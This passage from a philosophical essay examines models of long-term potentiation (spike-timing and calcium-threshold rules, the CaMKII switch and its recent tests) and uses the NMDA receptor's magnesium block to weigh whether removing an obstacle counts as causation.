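Twenty-five years ago, the gaps in these models were larger, and researchers acknowledged them openly. *Toward a Molecular Explanation for Long-Term Potentiation* presented its account as a working draft that was likely to contain errors. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver 2002) described the account at the time as a plausible but incomplete sketch, and its diagram of the steps after calcium entry ended in question marks.

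### Rules fitted to spike timing

Modellers did not have to wait for anyone to fill in the question marks. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo showed that the change in a synapse between cultured hippocampal neurons depends on the order in which the two cells fire. If the sending cell fires a few milliseconds before the receiving cell, the synapse gets stronger. If it fires a few milliseconds after, the synapse gets weaker. This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time at which the receiving cell fires minus the time at which the sending cell fires. The usual rule for the change in strength Δw from one pair of spikes is

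Δw = A₊·e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋·e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. Suppose A₊ is 1%, A₋ is 0.5%, τ₊ is 17 milliseconds and τ₋ is 34 milliseconds. If the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, the synapse strengthens by 1% × e^(−10/17), or about 0.56%. If it fires 10 milliseconds after, the synapse weakens by 0.5% × e^(−10/34), or about 0.37%.

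The rule fails when the pairs come at different frequencies. In 2001 Jesper Sjöström and colleagues paired spikes in neurons from the visual cortex of rats. When the sending cell fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, the synapses hardly changed at one pair every ten seconds but strengthened at higher frequencies. At 50 pairs a second, they strengthened regardless of which cell fired first.

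No choice of constants will make the pair rule fit this. If widely spaced pairs have no effect when the sending cell fires first, A₊ must be about zero, and then the rule can't produce strengthening at any frequency. A larger A₊ gives the wrong trend, because the strengthening and the weakening almost cancel at 50 pairs a second. At that rate the spikes of each cell are 20 milliseconds apart, so every spike of the receiving cell comes 10 milliseconds after one spike of the sending cell and 10 milliseconds before the next.

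Jean-Pascal Pfister and Wulfram Gerstner solved the problem in *Triplets of Spikes in a Model of Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2006). In the simplest version of their rule, strengthening requires three spikes, one from the sending cell and two from the receiving cell. The rule uses traces, which are variables that rise by one each time a given cell spikes and then decay. Whenever the receiving cell fires, the synapse strengthens by A₃·r·s, where r is a trace of the sending cell's spikes and s is a trace of the receiving cell's earlier spikes. Whenever the sending cell fires, the synapse weakens by A₋·q, where q is another trace of the receiving cell's spikes.

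For the visual cortex, Pfister and Gerstner fitted time constants of about 17 milliseconds for r, 114 for s and 34 for q, with A₃ at 0.65% and A₋ at 0.71%. When pairs are ten seconds apart, s decays to nothing before the next pair arrives, so the synapse does not strengthen. In a long train at 50 pairs a second, r is about 0.80 and s about 5.2 when the receiving cell fires, which strengthens the synapse by 2.7% per pair. The trace q is about 1.7 when the sending cell fires, which weakens the synapse by 1.2%. The net strengthening is therefore about 1.5% per pair. The table shows the change per pair under both rules, using the constants above.

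| Timing and frequency | Pair rule | Triplet rule | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending cell first, every 10 seconds | +0.56% | 0 | Little change |
| Receiving cell first, every 10 seconds | −0.37% | −0.53% | Weaker |
| Either order, 50 a second | About 0 | +1.5% | Stronger |

The triplet rule is a phenomenal model. Its traces could represent the glutamate bound to receptors or the calcium in the receiving cell, but its predictions don't depend on what the traces represent. No one could predict from the rule alone what a drug that blocks NMDA receptors would do. The fitted constants also differ between tissues. To fit recordings from hippocampal cultures, Pfister and Gerstner needed different values and had to restore a term for strengthening by pairs of spikes.

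### Calcium thresholds

In 2012, Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel proposed a model that is intermediate between a fitted rule and a molecular description. Spikes in either cell raise the calcium level in the receiving cell, which then decays. Calcium above a lower threshold tends to weaken the synapse, and calcium above a higher threshold also tends to strengthen it, so the outcome depends on how long calcium stays above each threshold.

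With one set of their constants, a spike in the sending cell adds 1 unit of calcium after a delay of 13.7 milliseconds, a spike in the receiving cell adds 2 units at once, and the calcium decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The thresholds are 1 and 1.3. If the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds first, its calcium arrives 3.7 milliseconds after the receiving cell's, when 1.66 of those 2 units remain. The total jumps to 2.66, and calcium spends about 18 milliseconds above the higher threshold. If the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds first, most of its calcium has gone by the time the sending cell's arrives, and the total spends only about 13 milliseconds above the higher threshold. In both cases calcium spends about 23 milliseconds above the lower threshold. The order of the spikes therefore matters because it changes how much the two inflows overlap.

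The title of Graupner and Brunel's paper says that the model "explains" how changes in a synapse depend on the pattern and rate of spikes. This claim is partly justified. Calcium is a real component, experimenters can block its entry, and the model correctly implies that LTP will then fail. On the weaker reading of Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, that is enough for the model to explain something. But the thresholds are only the calcium levels at which its effect changes, and the model does not describe what strengthens the synapse once calcium passes them. It is a mechanism sketch that omits CaMKII and the AMPA receptors.

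### CaMKII as a switch

The biophysicist John Lisman was interested in how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it, since cells constantly replace their proteins. In 1985 he proposed that a kinase could stay active if its copies phosphorylated each other. Old copies would phosphorylate new ones, so the memory would survive the replacement of every molecule. When biochemists found that CaMKII stays active after phosphorylating itself at T286, it seemed to be the kinase he had described.

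A simplified equation (much simpler than the published models) shows how such a switch could work. Let p be the proportion of subunits with a phosphate at T286:

dp/dt = k·p²·(1 − p) − d·p

The first term is the rate at which active subunits phosphorylate the others, and the second is the rate at which other enzymes, called phosphatases, remove the phosphates. If k is 1 and d is 0.16, p stays constant at 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, the phosphatases remove phosphates faster than the active subunits add them, so p falls to zero. Above 0.2, p approaches 0.8. A burst of calcium that pushes p past 0.2 would therefore leave the enzyme on indefinitely.

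This leads to testable predictions. A mutation that prevents phosphorylation at T286 should abolish lasting LTP. CaMKII should stay active for as long as the synapse stays strong. And a drug that temporarily inhibits the kinase should erase LTP permanently. If k falls from 1 to 0.5, the resting point at 0.8 disappears and p falls to zero, where it stays after the drug is gone.

### Tests of the switch

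The model's first prediction was impressively successful when Karl Peter Giese and colleagues tested it in 1998. They bred mice in which the amino acid alanine replaces the threonine at position 286, so the phosphate cannot attach there. The mutation, T286A, left the enzyme's ordinary response to calcium and calmodulin intact. The mice had no NMDA receptor-dependent LTP in the CA1 region of the hippocampus, and they did not learn to find a hidden platform in a pool of water.

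The second prediction had less support. In 2009 Seok-Jin Lee and colleagues imaged CaMKII in single dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses are found. They labelled the enzyme so that its fluorescence changed when it opened into its active form, then used a laser to release glutamate at one spine at a time. CaMKII became active in the stimulated spine but stayed active for only about a minute, although the spine remained enlarged long afterwards. The prediction was therefore wrong for most of the enzyme in the spine, though a defender of the switch could reply that a small group of molecules stayed active and was too faint to detect.

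Experiments with inhibitors are also evidence against the switch. Nicoll and Schulman write that many attempts to show that CaMKII maintains LTP failed, although they think recent evidence for a role of the enzyme's binding to GluN2B is better. *LTP expression mediated by autonomous activity of GluN2B-bound CaMKII*, by Rumian, Barker and colleagues (2024), reports that in slices of mouse hippocampus the CaMKII inhibitor AS397 reversed LTP when added one minute after the burst of stimulation, but not when added at fifteen minutes. If the enzyme's activity were storing the memory, the drug should have erased it at fifteen minutes as well.

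### Binding instead of activity

The result with the mutant mice then needs another explanation. *LTP induction by structural rather than enzymatic functions of CaMKII* (Tullis, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) points out that every earlier way of stopping the enzyme's activity, including the T286A mutation, had also interfered with its binding to GluN2B. In Woodward's terms, none of these manipulations was an intervention on activity with respect to LTP, because each could have affected LTP by disrupting this binding.

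To separate the two, Tullis and colleagues used an inhibitor called AS283. A kinase takes its phosphates from a molecule called ATP, and AS283 stops CaMKII from phosphorylating other proteins by sitting in the pocket where ATP would go. CaMKII binds well to GluN2B only if something fills that pocket, so it can still bind when AS283 is there.

In slices from normal mice, AS283 did not block LTP. LTP did not differ significantly between ten treated and ten untreated animals (P = 0.13), though this does not show that the drug had no effect. An older inhibitor that also prevents binding did block LTP, in four animals (P = 0.01). The result in T286A mice is harder to dismiss. These mice normally lack LTP, but adding AS283 to their slices restored it (P = 0.005). The switch model cannot explain this, because the mutation had already disabled the switch and the drug inhibited the enzyme further.

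Tullis and colleagues also worked out why AS283 might help. CaMKII phosphorylates GluN2B where the two proteins bind, which weakens the bond, and AS283 prevents this phosphorylation. With an altered GluN2B that could not be phosphorylated, the drug improved binding no more than ATP did, as expected if this was the reason. So the rescue of LTP involves another double prevention, in which the drug prevents CaMKII from weakening its own bond with GluN2B.

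They got converging results with a form of CaMKII that opens when a laser shines on it. Opening it was enough to make spines grow, which is a common sign of LTP. When a mutation prevented the enzyme from binding to GluN2B but left its activity intact, the spines did not grow significantly, so activity without binding was not sufficient.

The most striking result came from only three untreated mutant mice and four treated ones. But Rumian and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later restored LTP in T286A slices with two other drugs that fill the ATP pocket. They also mention earlier behavioural studies in which T286A mice learned very poorly, but remembered normally once extra training enabled them to learn. We should expect this if T286 matters for forming a memory but not for keeping it.

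### Disagreements since 2023

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *CaMKII autophosphorylation is the only enzymatic event required for synaptic memory*. They made neurons produce a version of CaMKII that was permanently open but could not phosphorylate anything. Responses through AMPA receptors rose to about 350% of those in neighbouring cells, compared with 314% for a version that was open and working. If CaMKII had to phosphorylate other proteins to strengthen a synapse, the version that could not do so should have had little or no effect.

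Chen and colleagues disagree with Rumian and colleagues about whether the next stage requires the enzyme's activity. Rumian and colleagues found that this activity is unnecessary for the first five minutes or so, becomes necessary within the first fifteen, and is then unnecessary again. They think the activity comes from binding to GluN2B, which holds the enzyme open independently of T286. Chen and colleagues found strengthening without any enzymatic activity, but they measured it two or three days after adding the altered gene, so their experiment could have missed a requirement that lasts only minutes.

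Chen and colleagues also think that the phosphate at T286 sustains the memory. When they applied a CaMKII inhibitor to unstimulated slices, the synapses weakened and did not recover after the drug was gone. If they also blocked phosphatases, the synapses did recover, which suggests that CaMKII must keep its phosphate to bind again. But drugs that block phosphatases affect many other proteins, and this experiment measured the ordinary strength of the synapses, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a trace of earlier memories. Rumian and colleagues have better evidence about the early phase. They tested LTP itself in T286A slices, where the phosphate could never attach, and LTP still lasted after they washed out the drug.

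Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the structural account but complicates its details. *CaMKII monomers are sufficient for GluN2B binding, co-condensation, and synaptic potentiation* (2025) reports that single subunits can bind to GluN2B and strengthen synapses. This poses a difficulty for the switch model, in which subunits of the same ring phosphorylate each other, though normal synapses may still use the whole ring to control when binding occurs.

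*The CaMKII D135N mutation blocks kinase activity and reduces GluN2B binding* (2026) re-examined the mutation that Chen and colleagues had used to disable the enzyme, believing that it left binding intact. Their main result still holds, because weaker binding should have made strengthening harder to find. But they had also found that the disabled enzyme could not support LTP unless it was held open, and they took this as evidence that CaMKII must phosphorylate itself. Weaker binding might instead explain why the disabled enzyme failed to support LTP.

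The review *CaMKII as a Multimodal Signalling Hub in Neural Connectivity and Vulnerability* (2026) treats the structural role as an addition to the classical account. It says CaMKII still has to phosphorylate other proteins to stabilise the changes. This fits the experiments on the start of LTP, but it conflicts with Rumian and colleagues if it means that the enzyme must keep working after the first 15 minutes.

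### Correct predictions from an incorrect mechanism

The switch model correctly predicted that LTP would fail without T286. It assumed that the phosphate was needed to keep the enzyme working, but in early LTP the phosphate seems instead to help the enzyme attach to GluN2B. Both accounts predict that LTP will fail in the mutant mice, so that result could not show which was right. They make different predictions about what an inhibitor would do in those mice, but researchers could not test these until they had an inhibitor that did not affect binding.

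In the vocabulary of mechanism, the switch was a how-possibly model that many people took for a how-actually one. It was unusually detailed, and biochemists had confirmed that CaMKII phosphorylates itself and stays active afterwards, but they lacked evidence that this activity keeps a synapse strong. The triplet rule had a better record of prediction in its own domain, and it could not be wrong about molecules because it included no claims about them. But it gave researchers no reason to test T286, AS283 or anything else inside the cell. The switch model led them to the right protein even though it was wrong about the mechanism. Craver's comparison of phenomenal and mechanistic models omits this advantage.

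In 2002, Craver judged only the molecular account of LTP, which he thought incomplete. A harsher judgment seems fair for the early models as a group. The timing rules gave predictions but no explanation. The switch model explained how a synapse could store a memory, but probably not how synapses actually store them.

### Whether laboratories study one phenomenon

Sullivan, who has worked in a laboratory that studies synaptic plasticity, doubts the assumption behind all this, that there is a single phenomenon to explain. Researchers produce LTP in rabbits, rats, mice and guinea pigs, in living animals and in slices, and with many patterns of stimulation. In earlier work she showed that one group of enzymes responds differently to different patterns, all of which supposedly produce LTP. Two laboratories that disagree about the mechanism may therefore each be right about a different mechanism.

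Researchers have sometimes divided LTP when they found different mechanisms. In the late 1980s, experiments showed that LTP in one hippocampal pathway does not need NMDA receptors, and researchers separated it from LTP that does. But Sullivan thinks convenience has also played a large part in how they classify LTP. The literature included more than 6,000 papers by 2004, and a classification with a separate entry for every protocol would have been unusable, so reviewers ignored differences that might have been causally important. The neuroscientist Robert Malenka complained in 2003 that people were citing differences in protocol as a "polite explanation" for conflicting results.

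The dispute over T286 shows that her worry matters in practice. One group had reported LTP in T286A mice with a fast protocol of 40 pulses a second. Chen and colleagues used the same protocol and found no LTP in these mice that depended on NMDA receptors. They also found that the protocol produces a little LTP even when a drug blocks those receptors, and even in cells without CaMKII. So the protocol can produce at least two effects at once, and someone who did not separate them could easily attribute an effect to the wrong mechanism.

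Her argument does less to undermine the claim that binding matters. Tullis and colleagues chose mild protocols similar to those in the older studies, so that a difference in protocol would be unlikely to explain the different result. They accept that some forms of LTP may need the enzyme's activity.

### Najenson's criticism of Craver

Craver thinks LTP matters to the explanation of memory because it is one level of a larger mechanism. In his 2002 paper, the levels are a mouse finding its way around, its hippocampus forming a map of the surroundings, synapses in the hippocampus undergoing LTP, and molecules such as NMDA receptors bringing LTP about. Each level is a component of the one above. Researchers connect the levels by changing something at one and looking for effects at another. For example, when they deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor in CA1 alone, the mice lost LTP there, had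 distorted maps and swam about at random in the water maze. Craver calls the result a mosaic because different sciences each contribute pieces.

By Craver's test, a part belongs to a mechanism if one can change the whole by changing the part, and the part by changing the whole. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, object that the second half of the test does not fit Woodward's idea of an intervention. A mouse's navigation consists partly of what its synapses do, so nobody can change one separately to see how it affects the other. They think researchers infer that something is a component because this best explains why it and the whole can't be changed separately.

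Najenson's *LTP Revisited* (2023) raises a different objection. On Craver's view, LTP in the hippocampus and LTP in the striatum (a region involved in habits) belong to different mechanisms because they help to explain different kinds of memory. Craver adds that people form habits slowly and memories of events quickly, so the synaptic changes should differ too. Najenson thinks this makes it hard to see why so many neuroscientists regard changes in synapses as a unifying explanation of memory.

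Najenson argues that relations between synapses and memory are unusually stable. Blocking protein synthesis impairs memory in the water maze, learned fear of a sound and learned fear of a place. Damage to the hippocampus impairs fear of the place but not of the sound. A model of synapses can therefore be used to answer what-if questions about more kinds of memory than a model of the hippocampus can, and Najenson counts this as greater explanatory power. Craver and Kaplan deny that applying to more cases makes a model explain any one of them better.

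Najenson is right that the mosaic view gives no special place to a component found in many mechanisms. But his main example is protein synthesis, which belongs to the late phase, and the relations in early LTP are less stable. NMDA receptors are essential at some synapses but not at others. Rumian and colleagues found that mice born with a GluN2B that cannot bind CaMKII still have LTP, and that drugs that block LTP in normal mice do not reduce it in these mutants. The mutants seem to have compensated by some other route. The increase in synaptic strength is the same sort of change in both groups, but explaining it requires identifying the route that produced it.

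## The magnesium block in the NMDA receptor: is removing a block a cause?

The calcium that sets off early LTP enters through NMDA receptors, and little enters unless the sending cell releases glutamate while the receiving cell is already depolarised. Neuroscientists therefore say that depolarisation causes calcium to enter. Depolarisation removes a magnesium ion that was blocking the channel, but it does not push the calcium through. Philosophers disagree about whether removing an obstacle counts as causing what happens next, and the magnesium block is a good test of their views because physiologists have measured most of its steps.

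### How magnesium blocks the channel

An NMDA receptor has a central pore and a gate that can close it. Glutamate opens the gate with the help of glycine. In a resting cell, hardly anything gets through even when the gate is open, because a magnesium ion from the fluid outside soon enters the pore and lodges there. Magnesium ions carry two positive charges, so the negative inside of the cell attracts them. Depolarisation weakens this attraction, the magnesium drifts back out, and sodium and calcium flow in. Zito and Scheuss (2009), in *NMDA Receptor Function and Physiological Modulation*, also describe a desensitised state in which the gate stays shut although glutamate is still attached. A shut gate and a blocked pore both stop the current, but depolarisation relieves only the magnesium block.

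The block gives these receptors an unusual response to voltage. At most excitatory synapses, the current shrinks as the cell depolarises, because the voltage driving positive ions inwards gets smaller, but at NMDA receptors the current grows. *Magnesium gates glutamate-activated channels in mouse central neurones* (1984) likens this to the behaviour of the sodium conductance in a nerve impulse. The effect disappears when experimenters leave magnesium out of the fluid. The current is then almost proportional to the voltage, according to the review *Magnesium Ions as Modulators of Voltage-Gated and Ligand-Gated Ion Channels*. Adding magnesium greatly reduces the inward current and hardly changes the outward one.

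*A quantitative description of NMDA receptor-channel kinetic behavior* (Jahr and Stevens, 1990) reports that adding magnesium broke up the long openings seen in single-channel recordings into bursts of very short ones. Apparently the gate stayed open throughout a burst while magnesium repeatedly interrupted the current.

In a second paper, *Voltage dependence of NMDA-activated macroscopic conductances predicted by single-channel kinetics* (1990), Jahr and Stevens used the rates from single channels to derive a formula for the conductance of a whole cell. Trpevski, Khodadadi and colleagues (2023), in *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials*, give the form that most modellers use:

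g = 1/(1 + 0.28·M·e^(−0.062V))

Here g is the fraction of open channels that magnesium leaves unblocked, M is the concentration of magnesium outside the cell in millimoles per litre (mM), and V is the voltage in millivolts (mV). At −70 mV and 1 mM, the exponential is e^4.34, or about 77, so g = 1/(1 + 21.5), or 4.4%. At 0 mV and the same concentration, the exponential is 1, so g = 1/1.28, or 78%.

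Trpevski and colleagues also reproduce the rates behind the formula. At −70 millivolts and 1 mM magnesium, an open pore stays clear for an average of about 0.05 milliseconds before an ion enters, and the ion stays for about 1.3 milliseconds. At 0 millivolts, the pore stays clear for about 1.1 milliseconds and the ion stays for about 0.4. Magnesium ions therefore enter and leave the pore hundreds of times a second at either voltage. Depolarisation makes them enter less often and leave sooner, so the usual description, in which it drives the magnesium out, is a simplification.

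The 4% figure is more reliable than the 78% figure. With the constants that Trpevski and colleagues list for the 1984 recordings, the formula gives 4% at −70 millivolts and 43% at 0, again at 1 mM. With constants from mouse cortical neurons, it gives 5% and 90%. The hippocampal model in *How to train your neuron* uses a different curve, which gives 3% and 58%. In all four cases, the block is nearly complete at rest and much weaker at 0 millivolts.

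Mauk's complaint that lookup tables could have replaced the Hodgkin–Huxley equations applies less to Jahr and Stevens's formula, because they took its constants from single channels and then predicted the behaviour of whole cells. M also stands for the amount of a real ion, magnesium, which researchers can change. The formula helps to explain why the conductance depends on voltage, although it does not describe which part of the pore holds the magnesium. It also assumes a steady voltage, whereas some channels take several milliseconds to unblock after a sudden change.

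### Why this is double prevention

A magnesium ion in the pore prevents calcium from entering, and depolarisation prevents magnesium from staying there. Calcium's much higher concentration outside the cell and the attraction of the negative interior drive it in. Depolarisation weakens that attraction, which alone would reduce calcium entry, but it increases entry overall because it removes the magnesium.

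The table shows the total inward current, carried mostly by sodium, through channels whose gates are open. Each value, in arbitrary units, is the unblocked fraction multiplied by the voltage's distance from 0 millivolts, where the net current is assumed to change direction.

| Voltage (millivolts) | Unblocked at 1 mM magnesium | Current at 1 mM magnesium | Current without magnesium |
|---|---|---|---|
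| −70 | 4% | 3 | 70 |
| −50 | 14% | 7 | 50 |
| −30 | 36% | 11 | 30 |
| 0 | 78% | 0 | 0 |

With magnesium present, depolarising the cell from −70 to −30 millivolts more than triples the current. Without magnesium, the same change cuts it by more than half. The effect of depolarisation on the block therefore accounts for the whole increase. (At 0 millivolts calcium still enters, but other positive ions leave at a rate that cancels the current.)

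Removing the block can also start a chain of ordinary productive causes. When part of a dendrite, one of a neuron's branches, reaches about −50 millivolts, some of the channels unblock. The ions that enter depolarise the dendrite further, which unblocks more channels. Trpevski and colleagues describe how this loop can keep the voltage raised for tens or hundreds of milliseconds, which is called a plateau potential. The loop alternates between production, when the entering charge depolarises the dendrite, and double prevention, when the depolarisation removes the block.

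The same question arises about glutamate, because a closed gate keeps calcium out just as magnesium does. If removing an obstacle never causes anything, then glutamate doesn't cause calcium to enter either, and depolarisation doesn't cause the inflow of sodium that produces a nerve impulse. Nearly every signal in the nervous system depends on opening channels to ions already under pressure to move. Someone who denies that double prevention is causation would have to redescribe all those signals.

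### Muscle contraction and the lac operon

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer makes the same point about muscles in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000). A muscle shortens when filaments of one protein, myosin, attach to filaments of another, actin, and pull. In a relaxed muscle, a strand of protein covers the sites on the actin where myosin attaches. A signal from a nerve makes the muscle fibre release calcium from an internal store. The calcium binds to a protein that shifts the strand aside, and the myosin attaches and pulls. The energy for the pull comes from ATP that the muscle has already broken down, not from the nerve.

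So if double prevention is not causation, nerve signals do not cause muscles to contract, and nobody has ever caused an arm to move by deciding to move it. Schaffer thinks this is absurd. Someone who holds that causation requires a physical connection can accept the conclusion and add that nerve signals do something else just as important, but then "cause" is a much less useful word than it seemed.

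Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) uses the example of the lac operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs to digest lactose. When there is no lactose, a protein called the repressor sits on the DNA beside these genes and stops the cell from copying them. When lactose arrives, the cell turns some of it into a related sugar, which binds to the repressor and changes its shape so that it comes off the DNA. The cell then copies the genes and makes the enzymes that digest lactose, but the sugar contributes neither energy nor material to the copying.

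Biologists regard the lac operon as a model case of a mechanism, and they say that lactose induces the enzymes. Woodward concludes that an account of mechanisms cannot require each step to transmit something to the next. His argument relies on how biologists use words, so it would not persuade anyone who thinks biologists speak loosely. But it does show that an account with this requirement would have to reject, or at least reword, some of their best-established explanations.

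### Physical connections and quasi-causation

Salmon and the philosopher Phil Dowe require cause and effect to be connected by physical processes that carry conserved quantities. Reiss (2019) reports in *Causal Explanation Is All There Is to Causation* that Dowe also requires the connecting process to make the effect more likely.

Depolarisation is physically connected to the calcium through the electric field across the membrane, which acts on calcium ions as well as magnesium ions. But the direct effect of depolarisation on calcium is to make it less likely to enter. Depolarisation makes calcium more likely to enter by removing magnesium from the pore, but this route is not a continuous physical connection, since a magnesium ion that leaves the pore transfers nothing to the calcium that enters later. By Dowe's full definition, depolarisation is therefore not a cause of calcium entry. Under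 a theory that required only some physical connection, depolarisation would count as a cause because of its direct effect on calcium, even though that effect makes entry less likely.

Dowe calls relations of this kind quasi-causation. Roughly, an omission quasi-causes an effect when a real process causes the effect and the missing thing would have stopped it by interfering with that process. Calcium moves down its concentration gradient, and magnesium in the pore would have stopped it, so the absence of magnesium is a quasi-cause of the calcium's entry. Depolarisation is also a quasi-cause, because it prevents the magnesium from staying in the pore.

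Dowe's definition describes the magnesium block correctly, but he still needs a reason to say that it describes something less than causation. He appeals to a feeling that such cases differ from ordinary causes. When a father fails to watch his child and the child runs into the road, the running seems to cause the accident in a way that the failure to watch does not. Fazekas and Kampis, in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, report Schaffer's reply that people have this feeling only if they already assume that causes must be connected to their effects. Dowe himself grants that beheading seems like a genuine cause of death, although it kills by keeping blood from the brain.

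Reiss adds that scientists have never found the distinction useful. They have thousands of verbs for particular kinds of causing, such as "phosphorylate", and he thinks they would have invented one for causing by absence if they had needed it. But they do seem to have such verbs for double prevention. Neurophysiologists say that depolarisation "unblocks" a channel or that one neuron "disinhibits" another, and geneticists say that lactose "derepresses" the lac genes. So scientists do mark the distinction, but they use these verbs for ways of causing something, not as alternatives to causing it.

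The philosopher Helen Beebee defends physical connections in a different way. According to Reiss, she holds that absences are never causes but can still appear in causal explanations, because an explanation gives information about an event's causal history, including what did not happen. The absence of magnesium from the pore would then be a good explanation of calcium entry. Reiss objects that too many things provide information about causes. We can learn something about the causes of a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Beebee would need some way to exclude the shadow but keep the absence of magnesium, and the obvious way is to ask whether the pole's height would have been different without the shadow, and whether calcium would still have entered if magnesium had been in the pore.

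### Can we describe the block without absences?

Fazekas and Kampis defend the view that causes must be physically connected to their effects. They argue that we can restate claims about absences in positive terms, since a negative claim and a positive one sometimes refer to the same thing. Physicists treat a "hole" in a crystal as a positively charged particle, but it is a band of electrons with one missing, and a description of the remaining electrons would account for everything the hole does. Similarly, a vacuum kills an unprotected person because the pressure inside the body is greater than the pressure outside, and this difference explains the death without the vacuum as a further cause.

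This works quite well for the empty pore. One could describe the walls of the pore, the water in it and the forces on the calcium ions as they pass through, instead of saying that calcium enters because there is no magnesium. The positive description is longer and more precise, and it doesn't mention an absence.

But it also doesn't mention depolarisation. To include that, Fazekas and Kampis would use their other proposal, that people arrive at some negative claims by comparing two scenarios. Someone who watches a player catch a billiard ball can tell that the catch prevented a score only if they also know that the ball would otherwise have gone into the pocket. In each scenario the events follow one another by ordinary pushes, and the absence of a score appears only when the two are compared.

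In the magnesium case, the first scenario is a resting cell in which a magnesium ion sits in the pore and calcium ions stay outside. In the second, the cell is depolarised, the magnesium leaves and calcium enters. Neither description contains an absence, so Fazekas and Kampis are right that the example does not refute the physical connection view on its own. Depolarisation and calcium entry both happen in the second scenario, unlike the catch and the missed score, which belong partly to different scenarios. But the second scenario alone does not show that the calcium would have stayed out without the depolarisation.

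Fazekas and Kampis's proposal therefore has a drawback. If a neuroscientist needs the comparison to know that depolarisation matters, then a description of what actually happened leaves out part of the explanation. They can say that the comparison is not itself a causal relation, but interventionists would reply that what the comparison reveals is just what they mean by a causal relation.

### Activities, production and dependence

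Machamer and Bogen distrust general theories of causation and prefer to name the particular activities in a mechanism. In this case, the membrane attracts magnesium, the magnesium blocks the pore, and calcium diffuses through once the pore is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions resting among the activities that such accounts recognise, so there seems to be no reason to exclude blocking. But calcium enters when the blocking stops, and the end of an activity is not another activity. Machamer accepted that things that fail to happen can be causally relevant, though he did not think they bring anything about.

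Stuart Glennan bases his theory on a similar distinction. He thinks production and relevance are two different concepts of cause and that production is more fundamental. On this view, depolarisation is relevant to calcium entry but does not produce it. This accurately describes the block without implying that depolarisation is unimportant.

Psillos and Ioannidis (2019), in *Mechanistic Causation*, doubt that production can be the fundamental concept. If a ball breaks a window while a canary sings nearby, the sound waves also strike the glass, so they are part of the complete physical process that produced exactly this breakage. To show that the song was irrelevant to whether the window broke, one must consider what would have happened without it. They conclude that production depends on difference-making.

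They have a good point about how we pick out the important parts of a process, but it is less clear that this shows production is unnecessary. Glennan could agree that we need comparisons to find out which features of a process matter, and still say that those features must belong to an actual process.

Psillos and Ioannidis hold that mechanisms are networks of difference-making relations, and they use scurvy as an example. A lack of vitamin C causes the disease, though no physical process connects the missing vitamin to the bleeding gums. It would be strange to conclude that scurvy has no mechanism. Two enzymes need vitamin C to make collagen, a protein abundant in gums, skin and bones, so these tissues are damaged first when the vitamin is missing. Each step depends on the one before it, and biochemists can describe the steps in detail.

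On Woodward's account, depolarisation is a cause of calcium entry through the NMDA receptor, because if an experimenter opens the gates with glutamate and then changes the voltage with a clamp, the amount of calcium that enters changes. Removing magnesium from the fluid is also a cause on this account. According to Fazekas and Kampis, Craver argued for adopting Woodward's account on the grounds that negative causation exists.

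Interventionists can distinguish production from double prevention without making production a condition of causation. Pushing and unblocking are both ways of changing one thing by changing another, but further interventions reveal the difference between them. As the table shows, the effect of depolarisation on the current reverses when magnesium is removed. This would not happen if depolarisation were pushing ions in.

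Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that there are two concepts of causation, production and dependence, and that neither can replace the other. In one example, Suzy flies a bomber towards a target, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy who would have shot her down, and she destroys the target. The bombing depends on Billy, but he does nothing to produce it. Hall thinks production is determined by what happens between cause and effect, whereas dependence can be affected by things elsewhere, such as whether the enemy had orders to turn back.

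The magnesium block illustrates this contrast. In a depolarised cell in ordinary fluid, calcium enters through the clear pore, and its entry depends on the depolarisation. In fluid without magnesium, calcium ions could pass through the same pore in the same way, at the same voltage, but the depolarisation would not have helped them enter. The same process produces the flow in both cases, and only its dependence on the depolarisation differs.

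Hall's view seems the most useful of these for describing the receptor, because it keeps both facts. But he needs to explain why production and double prevention should both be called causation. Woodward can offer a reason, which is that both allow someone to change the effect by changing the cause.

### Stable and unstable double preventions

Some double preventions seem more like causes than others. Woodward thinks this depends partly on how far the dependence would survive changes in other conditions, which he calls its stability (*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, 2006; *Causation in Biology*, 2010). David Lewis gives an example of an unstable dependence. He writes a reference that gets somebody a job in another city, where they meet their future spouse and have children. The children would not have existed without the reference, but it sounds odd to say that the reference caused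 them to exist, because many small changes would have broken the connection.

Billy's contribution to the bombing is also fairly unstable, because the enemy pilot might have missed or run out of fuel. The lac operon is much more reliable. Lactose releases the repressor in one generation of bacteria after another, though the cells make few of the enzymes if they also have plenty of glucose.

The effect of depolarisation on the magnesium block is also stable under moderate changes in magnesium concentration. If the concentration falls to 0.5 mM, the unblocked fraction still rises from 9% at −70 mV to 88% at 0 mV. If it doubles to 2 mM, the fraction rises from 2% to 64% over the same range. The dependence disappears only if there is almost no magnesium, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. Productive relations can be less stable. A billiard ball may bounce off five cushions and knock another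 ball into a pocket through a complete chain of contacts, yet a very slight tilt of the table could make it miss.

The effects of removing the block may be less stable. Plateau potentials are all-or-none, so a little more glutamate can turn a small response into a full one. Trpevski and colleagues simulated clusters of synapses on neurons in the striatum and found that the all-or-none behaviour was very sensitive to the steepness of the block, the 0.062 in the formula. Earlier modellers had changed the constants without giving a reason, and all but one of the studies Trpevski and colleagues list had made the curve steeper. When glutamate in the simulation could also spill out of the synapses and reach nearby receptors, the behaviour persisted over a wide range of slopes.

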